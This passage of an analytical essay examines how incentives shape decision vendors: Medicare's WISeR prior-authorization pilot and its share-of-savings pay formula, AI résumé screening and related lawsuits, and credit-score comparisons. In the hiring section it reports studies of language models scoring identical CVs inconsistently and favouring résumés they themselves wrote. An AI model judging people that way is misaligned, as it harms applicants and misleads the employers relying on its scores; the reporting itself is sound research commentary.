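Existing records are not detailed enough to link changes in denials to changes of vendor. CMS began a pilot programme in 2026 to collect denial data by plan and type of service, and expects to require such data from 2027. KFF expects it to take several years for the data to become available. The inspector general has also asked CMS to record which contractor handled each request, but CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. Unless CMS records the contractor, the new data may show that an insurer's denials rose but not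 that it had changed vendors.

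## A Medicare pilot that pays vendors a share of averted spending

Private insurers seldom publish what they pay their reviewers, so it is hard to tell how much a vendor gains from a refusal. Medicare has published its payment formula, and a lawsuit has made public some of its correspondence with vendors. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot introduced prior authorization for more than a dozen procedures in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval in advance. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million patients.

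### Six vendors and one buyer

CMS had planned to choose one vendor for each of four regions but ended up with one for each state. It assigned Texas to Cohere Health, New Jersey to Genzeon, Oklahoma to Humata Health, Ohio to Innovaccer, Washington to Virtix Health and Arizona to Zyter. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS announced the companies on November 6, 2025, eight weeks before they had to start work.

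A doctor who plans one of the procedures sends the vendor a request with the relevant medical records. The vendor's software may approve the request by itself, but a clinician must review it before the vendor can refuse it. Vendors normally have three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's health. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the vendor.

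Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient. Medicare then withholds payment until the vendor has reviewed the claim, so the doctor may go unpaid. Formal appeals carry the same risk, because nobody can appeal an advance refusal. The doctor first has to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and receive a denial. Many patients will presumably go without the procedure, so their refusals will never be appealed.

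CMS itself decides which procedures need approval. It left out procedures where a delay could endanger the patient and looked for ones common or expensive enough to make reviews worthwhile. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. If CMS added them, wrongful refusals would become more dangerous even if the vendors and software stayed the same.

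### Experience as an entry requirement

Only one of the nine essay questions for applicants concerned savings. CMS also required applicants to disclose any sanctions, fraud investigations or bankruptcies. Its requirements cover matters such as clinical expertise and data security but set no minimum for savings. The published rules are therefore no evidence that CMS picked the harshest vendors, although the savings estimates may still have influenced its choice.

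Selection could also have occurred through private insurers' earlier purchases. CMS wanted companies with experience of prior authorization for other payers, so those purchases helped determine who could apply. If the insurers had favoured harsh vendors, the most experienced applicants would also tend to be harsh, even if CMS ignored their savings estimates. Testing this would require data on how often successful and unsuccessful applicants refused comparable requests in their earlier work.

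### From a refusal to a payment

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how it calculates the payment for each refusal:

1. CMS works out a regional benchmark, which is the average amount Medicare paid in that state when it covered the procedure during the previous 12 months. The average includes most other items on the same day's bill and leaves out the patient's own share.
2. It subtracts a discount for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. The discount is the percentage of claims for the procedure that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025.
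3. It multiplies the result by 25 percent, the vendor's share.
4. It applies a quality multiplier. A vendor that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points gets its full payment, one with 60 to 84 percent gets 95 percent of it, and one with less gets 90 percent.

If B is the benchmark, d the discount and q the quality multiplier, the vendor receives

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

The vendor earns nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor then approves it. If the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal, CMS takes back the vendor's payment. Several refusals of the same procedure for the same patient and doctor within 120 days count only once.

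Other accounts give a lower rate. HFMA, a professional association for health-care finance, quotes a hospital group's figure of 10 to 20 percent, and EFF wrote in March 2026 that the rate was up to 20 percent. The difference may be due to a change in the payment method, which CMS added to its guide nine days before the launch.

The discount removes less than it appears to. Suppose Medicare used to deny 3 claims in 100 and the vendor refuses 10 in 100, including the same 3. The vendor has prevented 7 payments that Medicare would have made. But the formula takes 3 percent off the value of all 10 refusals, so the vendor earns its share on 9.7 payments instead of 7.

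The formula also leaves out the cost of any care the patient receives instead. If one in ten refusals of a $1,000 injection led to a $10,000 operation, Medicare would save nothing on average, yet it would still owe the vendor a share of the supposed savings. CMS says it may monitor whether patients turn to surgery or pain medication, but it would do so to check quality of care, not to calculate savings.

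The 120-day limit is another reason a vendor's pay can differ from Medicare's savings. If a doctor asks again after five months, that counts as a new request. Under the rules in the guide, the vendor appears to keep its payment for the first refusal even if it approves the second request and Medicare has only postponed the expense.

### What a wrongful refusal earns

To illustrate how the rules treat errors, suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 3 percent, a figure CMS uses in its own example. A correct refusal earns the vendor $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $242.50. If resubmissions and appeals reverse one in five wrongful refusals and none of the correct ones, a wrongful refusal earns $194 on average.

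| Refusals | Quality multiplier | Vendor's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct | 100% | $242,500 |
| 1,000 correct and 300 wrongful | 100% | $300,700 |
| 1,000 correct and 300 wrongful | 95% | $285,665 |
| 1,000 correct and 300 wrongful | 90% | $270,630 |

Even with the largest possible quality cut, the 300 wrongful refusals raise the vendor's pay by $28,130, or 11.6 percent. The percentage would be the same if the vendor's share were 15 percent instead of 25, because the share scales every payment by the same proportion. The cut outweighs the gain from the extra refusals only if there are fewer than 139 of them, or if resubmissions and appeals reverse more than about 63 percent of the 300.

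The quality cut also does little to deter further errors by a vendor that already scores below 60 percent, because the multiplier stays at 90 percent however many more errors the vendor makes.

Vendors have a stronger incentive to wrongly refuse more expensive procedures. With a benchmark of $20,000, a vendor earns $4,850 for each refusal that stands, though a clinician may need little more time to review the request than to review one for a $1,000 injection.

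### Costs and penalties outside the formula

The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing requests, which vendors pay. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason to decide correctly the first time, since vendors get no extra money for handling resubmissions. In the example with the full quality cut, each wrongful refusal adds about $94 to the vendor's pay. A clinician's review, two resubmissions and a conversation with the doctor could easily cost more than that, and wrongful refusals would then lose money. For the $20,000 procedure, the corresponding figure is about $1,875, which leaves far more room for profit.

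Reviewing a request costs a WISeR vendor money, but approving it earns nothing. If doctors in a state requested only necessary procedures, a perfectly accurate vendor would review every request and have no income. Other insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for some of its reviews, so it can cover its costs when it approves, whereas a WISeR vendor has to refuse enough requests to cover its costs.

This also affects doctors with good records. The pilot exempts doctors from review if they submitted at least ten requests and the vendor approved at least 90 percent of them. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026. Suppose a doctor's 100 requests bring the vendor five paid refusals, worth $1,212.50 in the example. The vendor gains from exempting the doctor only if reviewing a request costs more than about $12 on average. CMS does not let vendors require an approval rate above 90 percent,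 but the vendors' decisions determine which doctors reach it.

Penalties outside the payment formula could matter more than the quality score. CMS audits whether vendors' decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and it can withhold pay, demand a corrective plan or dismiss a vendor. If the figures in the table cover one quarter, a fifth of the vendor's normal pay is profit, and its agreement has eight quarters left, dismissal would cost the vendor $388,000 in profit. Raising the chance of dismissal by about 7 percentage points would then cancel the $28,130 gained from wrongful refusals.

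It is hard to say whether vendors fear dismissal that much. To replace a vendor, CMS would have to find another, connect it to Medicare's claims system and teach a whole state's doctors a new procedure. A vendor might reasonably expect CMS to tolerate a lot before doing that.

Humata, one of the vendors, may already have the evidence needed to isolate the effect of pay. A Humata representative told HFMA that the vendors had no say in the payment structure and that private payers compensate the company differently. If Humata refused requests more often for Medicare than for those payers, with the same procedures and similar patients, the difference in pay would be a likely cause.

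### The first months

EFF sued CMS for records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first release, about 1,000 pages that include contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors.

The records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. They also show that Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Both vendors had the same buyer and pay formula, and both had to follow Medicare's coverage rules.

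The contrast therefore gives some support to the premise that vendors differ, but it is poor evidence of what they were trying to achieve. Innovaccer attributed its plan to the short preparation time and would have earned nothing from the approvals. Virtix Health may have received weaker or less complete requests than other vendors. Virtix tells doctors that qualified clinicians review every refusal, as CMS requires, but this does not explain why there were so many refusals.

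Some refusals may have had little to do with medical need. The participant guide also lets vendors refuse requests that contain technical errors, and its conditions for payment do not exclude these refusals as long as the request includes a few basic details. A vendor could therefore earn money when a doctor never corrects a paperwork mistake. According to EFF, two vendors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, but that figure does not show how many of the refusals involved uncorrected paperwork mistakes.

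CMS noticed many of the problems itself. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that it sent to four of the six vendors between January and March:

| Vendor | What CMS objected to |
|---|---|
| Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
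| Innovaccer | A website for requests that was still not working a month after it was due |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay if it missed further deadlines. EFF reports that Virtix also had to submit a corrective plan.

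Delays seem to have done much of the harm to patients. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio told CMS in March that patients were crying in pain while they waited for decisions from Innovaccer, which had earlier planned to approve every request. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks. Only 16 hospitals took part, and hospitals lose income when patients cannot have procedures, but the survey results fit the complaints from other states.

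EFF links these delays and refusals to the vendors' financial incentive to refuse care. This explanation is not very convincing for the delays, because the formula pays nothing for a request that a vendor leaves unanswered, and a rushed launch explains them better. The incentive is a more plausible explanation for the refusals, but the records do not show what the same vendors would have refused under another form of pay.

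Federal officials defend the pilot as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe it as "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Both could be right, since a programme that stops fraudulent claims may also delay legitimate ones.

### The fall in treatment

In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published the first study of the pilot's effects, by the health economist Hannah Neprash and the physician Michael Barnett. They used a database of more than 300 million patient records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Comparing the two groups of states guards against mistaking a national trend for an effect of the pilot.

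Steroid injections for back pain, the most common procedure in the pilot, fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20 percent. Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in procedures that CMS had planned to include but never did, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

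Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes before any statistical adjustment:

| Procedures | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted procedures | −22% | −4% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row is the study's best evidence that prior authorization caused the fall, but use of the procedures in that row also ended up about 7 percent lower in the pilot states than if it had grown as it did elsewhere. This difference may well be due to chance. If it reflected a general slowdown in the pilot states, the same slowdown would account for part of the fall in the targeted procedures. Removing it from the unadjusted figures would leave a fall of about 13 percent for both groups.

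The published accounts also differ on whose treatment the study counted. The University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says the figures cover patients in traditional Medicare, while Levin-Scherz says they were not restricted to Medicare. If the study included other patients, the pilot's effect on Medicare patients must have been larger than the reported effect, because the new rules did not apply to those other patients.

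The reduction in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, while the reduction in other procedures shrank only from 21 to 18 percent. Start-up problems probably explain part of the early fall, since unanswered requests reduce treatment just as refusals do. Doctors may also have learned which documents to send. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett warns that the extra work might cause "relatively little change in who gets care".

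Some doctors may have stopped requesting the procedures, as doctors in Vermont did with EviCore. Medicare keeps all the savings when that happens, because the formula pays vendors only for refusals. This gives WISeR vendors less reason to discourage requests than EviCore has under its risk contracts, where any fall in spending can raise its income.

Prior authorization can reduce treatment even when reviewers don't receive a share of the savings. Medicare already required approval for a few procedures that hospitals perform on outpatients, such as eyelid surgery and the treatment of varicose veins. CMS says this contributed to a decline in its spending on five of them, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews, not a share of the spending they prevent. The fall in WISeR states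 might therefore have been similar if the vendors had been paid the same way.

CMS also points to its earlier experience with requiring approval for repeated ambulance journeys. An evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. That is encouraging, but such measures would miss much of the harm WISeR could do, because a patient who wrongly goes without a back injection is more likely to spend months in pain than to die or go to hospital.

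According to Neprash, the key question that the study cannot yet answer is whether the patients needed the treatment they did not get. The study measured the total reduction in treatment, which corresponds to S in the earlier calculation, but not how much of it was waste (W) and how much was needed care (H). The reported results also combine all six states, so they do not show whether treatment fell more in the states with stricter vendors.

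### Objections in Congress

Patients in the pilot states cannot choose another vendor, and switching to a private Medicare plan would usually mean more prior authorization. They can, however, complain to their representatives in Congress, an option that is of little use against a vendor hired by a private insurer.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR effectively transferred decisions on some Medicare claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that a July attempt to take up a repeal in the Senate failed 46 to 50 along party lines.

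The spending bill then stalled. According to Hanson, Congress passed a temporary funding law that keeps the pilot running and expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats, whose senators supported the repeal, take control of both chambers on January 3. If Congress ends the pilot, lenient vendors will lose their contracts along with harsh ones, so this kind of political pressure does not favour gentler systems.

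### Renewal in 2028

The vendors' first agreements run until the end of 2028. Selection would occur if CMS then kept the vendors that saved the most and replaced those that approved more, with too little regard for whether their decisions were correct. Until then, the pilot can provide evidence on how vendors are paid and how they differ, but not on which ones CMS keeps.

Comparing vendors by their savings would be unfair as well as risky for patients, because spending differs so much between states. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. If Innovaccer in Ohio and Humata in Oklahoma each prevented a tenth of this spending, Innovaccer would save $14.30 per person and Humata $67.40, so Humata would look almost five times as effective even though the two were equally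 strict.

CMS will have better information than most private insurers, because it audits individual decisions and calculates a quality score for each vendor. It also has a legal reason to use that information, because the law behind the pilot authorises tests that reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. CMS will use an independent evaluation to judge whether the pilot meets the requirements for expansion. It would therefore find it harder to justify renewing a vendor with high savings and poor audit results than would an insurer judged mainly on its costs.

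The letters from early 2026 give a first impression of what CMS objects to in a vendor. As Hanson describes them, they concern late decisions, missing letters, unfinished software and, in Virtix's case, questionable refusals. CMS does not complain in any of them that a vendor saved too little. But it waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the vendors' pay, so it had no final savings figures for any of them until late July.

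## Hiring: vendors that screen applicants

An employer cannot audit a rejected application the way CMS can audit a Medicare vendor's refusals. CMS can check a refusal against the medical records and coverage rules, but the employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### What an employer can measure

An employer knows what it spends per hire, how long a post stays empty and how many recruits are still there a year later. These figures can make a needlessly strict filter look efficient.

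Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 posts, and 300 of them would do the job well. A hypothetical vendor, Elm, passes 400 applicants to the employer's recruiters, including 240 of the good ones. Its rival, Fir, sells the same software with an extra rule that rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. Half of the applicants Elm passes have such a gap, which is unrelated to how well they would do the job. The recruiters spend $50 on each applicant they receive. Their interviews reveal little, so the people they hire are about as good as the average applicant the vendor passes.

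| Vendor | Applicants passed | Review cost per hire | Hires who do the job well | Good applicants the software rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 400 | $1,000 | 60% | 60 |
| Fir | 200 | $500 | 60% | 180 |

The employer sees every figure except those in the last column. Fir seems to find equally good staff at half the cost, but the employer could have saved the same money by discarding half of Elm's list at random. A random cut would have spread the extra rejections across the list, whereas Fir's rule puts them all on people with gaps, who have no chance with any employer that buys Fir.

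However, both vendors fill 20 posts. An employer that rejects a good applicant usually hires somebody else, so a stricter hiring filter mainly changes who works, not how many people do. This differs from insurance, where nobody else receives the needed treatment that an insurer refuses. A hiring filter does the most damage when it repeatedly rejects the same people for reasons unrelated to the job.

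The employer could test a filter by hiring a few of the people it rejects. A random test would be expensive, because only 180 of Fir's 800 rejected applicants are good, so ten such hires would include about two good workers. Testing the gap rule alone would cost almost nothing, because ten hires from the 200 people the rule removed would include about six good workers, as many as usual. But the employer could run this test only if it knew the rule existed.

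### Suitable people whom filters exclude

Rules like Fir's are common. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller et al., 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, draws on a survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months, and 88 percent of employers agreed that their process rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description.

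The 88 percent figure is striking because it comes from buyers, but it measures what executives believe, not how many good applicants they lost. Employers also write the job descriptions, so much of this exclusion comes from their own settings and would continue if they changed vendors.

Fuller and colleagues' best-known figure is their estimate of 27 million "hidden workers" in the United States, including people who are not looking for a job but would take one under the right conditions. Software is only one of the reasons they lack full-time work. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) misuses the figure by attributing the exclusion of all 27 million from full-time work to automated hiring systems.

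### What vendors offer and disclose

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what 18 vendors of applicant assessments had disclosed about how they built and tested their products. *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a Brookings publication by two of the same researchers, reports that the industry rarely disclosed how its methods worked or how it tried to avoid bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) adds that the vendors varied substantially in how they validated their products, which means checking that a score predicts performance at work. An employer would have struggled to compare them on anything except price, speed and the vendors' own claims.

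*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews a field that now extends from résumé-matching software to AI agents that do recruiting work. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which offers features that compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits, and find past applicants who might suit a new post.

Recent tests suggest that language models can reject applicants for reasons no employer would choose. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports on two AI recruitment platforms. The same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, and generic CVs written by AI scored higher than human ones even when they lacked obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample. Recruiters who see only the short list would be unlikely to notice either fault.

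*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumés were written by the same language model that judged them were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. This preference doesn't benefit the employer, but it causes no loss that the employer can see.

### Screening that helped

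A fair evaluation of screening software compares it with the recruiters it replaces, who have prejudices of their own. David Autor and David Scarborough made such a comparison in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), which studied a retail company whose 1,363 stores switched from informal hiring to a computerised job test within a year. The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants did worse on it. The typical length of employment rose by 10 percent or more for both minority and other workers.

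Autor and Scarborough argue that store managers had already taken expected differences between groups into account, so the test gave them better information about individuals without making them harsher towards minorities as a group. In this case, a vendor could improve retention, which employers pay for, without the harm that critics of testing had predicted. However, the study covers only one company, and retention again describes only the people it hired.

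*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) dealt with the rejected applicants more directly. It used past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare the company's recruiters with two algorithms. The standard algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both had a predicted chance of 20 percent, it favoured the one whose estimate was less precise, because interviewing that person would provide more information.

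| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired | Interviews per 100 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% | 313 |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% | 370 |

The last column is calculated from the hire rates. Both algorithms save the company hundreds of interviews, but an employer comparing vendors on this figure would choose the standard one, which saves another 57 interviews per 100 hires. Compared with its recruiters' choices, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants it interviewed would then fall by more than half, whereas the slightly less efficient algorithm would have more than doubled that share. This is the best illustration in hiring of how a buying metric could favour the product that excludes more people from a disadvantaged group, although no vendors competed in the study.

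Li and colleagues had to estimate the hire rates for people the company never interviewed, which they did using interviewed applicants with similar résumés. To check the estimates, they compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The applicants strict recruiters let through did no better than those lenient recruiters let through, so the recruiters do not seem to have spotted talent that the data missed.

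Being hired also partly reflects the tastes of the company's interviewers, so it is an imperfect measure of how good someone is at the job. For the few hires with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores matched the ratings better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. An employer could therefore ask a vendor to explore, and probably get good staff. It is less clear whether the employer would pay for this, because the extra interviews cost money now and what it learns from them improves hiring only later.

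### One vendor, many employers

An arbitrary filter does more damage when many employers buy it. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in a 2021 paper that sensible purchases can lead to a monoculture that leaves the buyers worse off.

Their model has two firms that hire one person each, in random order. An example with invented figures shows the mechanism. Suppose that one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A firm's own test ranks the outstanding applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. A vendor's shared test does slightly better, with 55, 25 and 20 percent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant:

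| Firm's choice | If the other firm uses its own test | If the other firm uses the shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Own test | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Shared test | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the shared test, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, down from 41.3 percent when both used their own tests. The chance that this applicant is left without a job rises from 17.5 to 20 percent. If the first firm overlooks the applicant, the second firm's own test would correct the mistake 65 percent of the time, because it assesses applicants independently, while the shared test would do so only 56 percent of the time. Neither firm in this example picked a harsh vendor or a bad proxy, since the shared test is more accurate than their own.

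Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the danger of monoculture (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They mainly object to the claim that it must leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants miss out however firms choose. Separate algorithms can also exclude a good candidate. If one firm ranks three people A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, and B gets no job despite coming second on both lists. A single algorithm might even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to inspect.

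The point about the fixed number of jobs is persuasive, and it also applies to Elm and Fir. It does not hold when firms pursue the same candidates and some searches fail. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies how firms that see the same scores should choose whom to interview to reduce such inefficiencies. More importantly, a flawed filter still harms the people it excludes, even if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan agree that monoculture could systematically exclude a group if all the available algorithms had extreme biases, but they consider it far from clear that monoculture raises this risk in general.

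In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested these worries on real decisions. They obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, dating from 2018 to 2022, from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The proxy objective was therefore resemblance to current staff, and the client influenced it mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

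Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Overall, it recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, called adverse impact, if the difference is also statistically significant, so the pooled results looked acceptable. But Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and those 82 received about 26 percent of applications from Black applicants. A buyer who relied on the vendor's overall figure would have missed this. Adverse impact does not prove unlawful discrimination, and the study could not show whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

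The study also followed people who applied for several jobs. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each decision were independent and every position had this rejection rate, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02 percent of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10 percent for four positions and 4 percent for ten. One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so people who applied to another of its clients in that time were judged on the same results.

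Some of these applicants may have been weak enough that independent employers would also have rejected them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. They compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to large US firms, where repeated rejection was about as common as expected by chance. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ.

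In a more reassuring simulation, researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants would still have to find the employers using those models. They would need to apply to about 25 employers to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

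### Whether the vendor is the employer's agent

Lawsuits could make a vendor pay for rejections that cost its clients nothing. The most important is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

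US employment discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday does not employ the people it screens. But the law also covers employers' agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that theory, because the complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She did not accept the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The ruling means that a screening vendor can be liable as an agent if it does what the complaint alleged, but Lin did not decide whether Workday had done so.

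Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also answer claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state. Lin also let stand a claim that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as employment gaps, to reject people. A rule like Fir's could therefore be unlawful if it substitutes for asking about disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

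The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since Lin provisionally allowed it to proceed as a group action in May 2025, and by September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking class status (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). On November 10 Workday asked the court to deny class status and to break up the group bringing the age claim. Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and its own staff decide whom to reject, so the court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

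If Lin accepts this argument, vendors could be liable but pay little, because few applicants can afford to sue over one job. The argument does have some merit where employers control the settings.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence about the feature's effect, since people who join a lawsuit over rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants at both groups of employers.

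*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an AI vendor's scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on reports about consumers (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). That law gives people the right to learn about such reports and dispute errors in them. The plaintiffs would not need to prove discrimination or show that Eightfold was an employer's agent. The question was still open as of October 2026. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn that a score exists and correct it, but employers would not learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

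Private suits like these may matter more because federal enforcement is weakening. Mills notes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that pursuing employers over unequal effects without proof of intent contradicts the main employment discrimination law.

### How far the argument applies to hiring

Of the argument's five premises, the one about exit has the best support in hiring, because applicants can hardly avoid an employer's vendor and may encounter the same one at the next employer. The products also differ in ways that matter to applicants, as the two algorithms in Li and colleagues' study show, but there is no good public comparison of rival vendors on the same applicants.

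Employers plausibly choose vendors on cost and speed. Li and colleagues cite surveys in which organisations hoped screening tools would identify qualified candidates efficiently and fill vacancies faster. But no published bids or contract reviews show how much weight employers gave to each aim, or that any employer dropped a vendor for passing too many applicants. Pymetrics' data cover only its own clients, so they can't show whether employers were switching to it or leaving it because of whom it rejected.

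The premise that vendors achieve good figures at applicants' expense needs the most revision. An employer saves money by reading fewer applications, but it gains nothing from rejecting good applicants in particular. If a sensible filter and an arbitrary one shorten the list equally and the recruits stay, the employer has no reason to prefer either. Competition among hiring vendors is therefore less likely to reward harm directly than to leave it undetected. The audits required by New York City's bias-audit law measure differences between groups, so they would not detect a filter that rejects good applicants of every group equally.

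## Credit scoring: lenders that choose among scores

Competition among vendors should do less damage in credit scoring than in health insurance, because lenders can check a score against the loans that went bad. This seems to hold when lenders keep the loans they make, but many US mortgage lenders sell theirs and so have an incentive to prefer the more generous score.

### How lenders compare scores

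A score of 700 may mean a different default risk depending on the vendor. Lenders therefore compare scores by price and by how many applicants each would let them approve at a given default rate. FICO, whose scores have long been the standard in US mortgage lending, advertises that its newer FICO 10T could let lenders raise mortgage approval rates by 5 percent without taking more risk.

A fair comparison of credit scores has to use the same loans. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, analysed 45.2 million US mortgages for the actuarial firm Milliman. Of the loans made in 2018, 6.0 percent at some point fell 90 days behind, compared with 1.6 percent of those made in 2021. Average FICO scores were similar, at 747 and 756, so most of the difference probably came from the pandemic and other economic conditions. A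 lender that changed vendors between those years and saw its defaults fall would have learned little about the new vendor.

Even a fair comparison can end in a tie. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of them have thin files, meaning credit records that cover few loans or few years. Two hypothetical scores, Oak and Pine, each approve 800 people:

| Which score approves | Thick files | Thin files | Would default |
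|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 620 | 100 | 18 |
| Only Oak | 70 | 10 | 6 |
| Only Pine | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| Neither | 80 | 40 | Unknown |

With either score, Oak or Pine, the lender approves 80 percent of applicants and 3 percent of its borrowers default. But it approves 55 percent of applicants with thin credit files if it uses Oak, and 75 percent if it uses Pine. The two scores lead to different decisions on 160 people, 148 of whom would repay. A lender that looks only at the overall approval rate, default rate and price will buy whichever score is cheaper.

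Now suppose the lender buys both scores. People who pass only one of them default at a rate of 7.5 percent, three times the rate of those who pass both. If a repaid loan earns $5,000 and a default costs $80,000, the 80 people who pass only Pine would bring in $370,000 and cost $480,000, and the same is true of the 80 who pass only Oak. A lender that keeps its loans should therefore refuse both groups, which makes it stricter than it would be with either score alone. A lender that sells every loan at a profit of $5,000 and bears none of the defaults gains $800,000 by approving all 160, so the extra score makes it more lenient.

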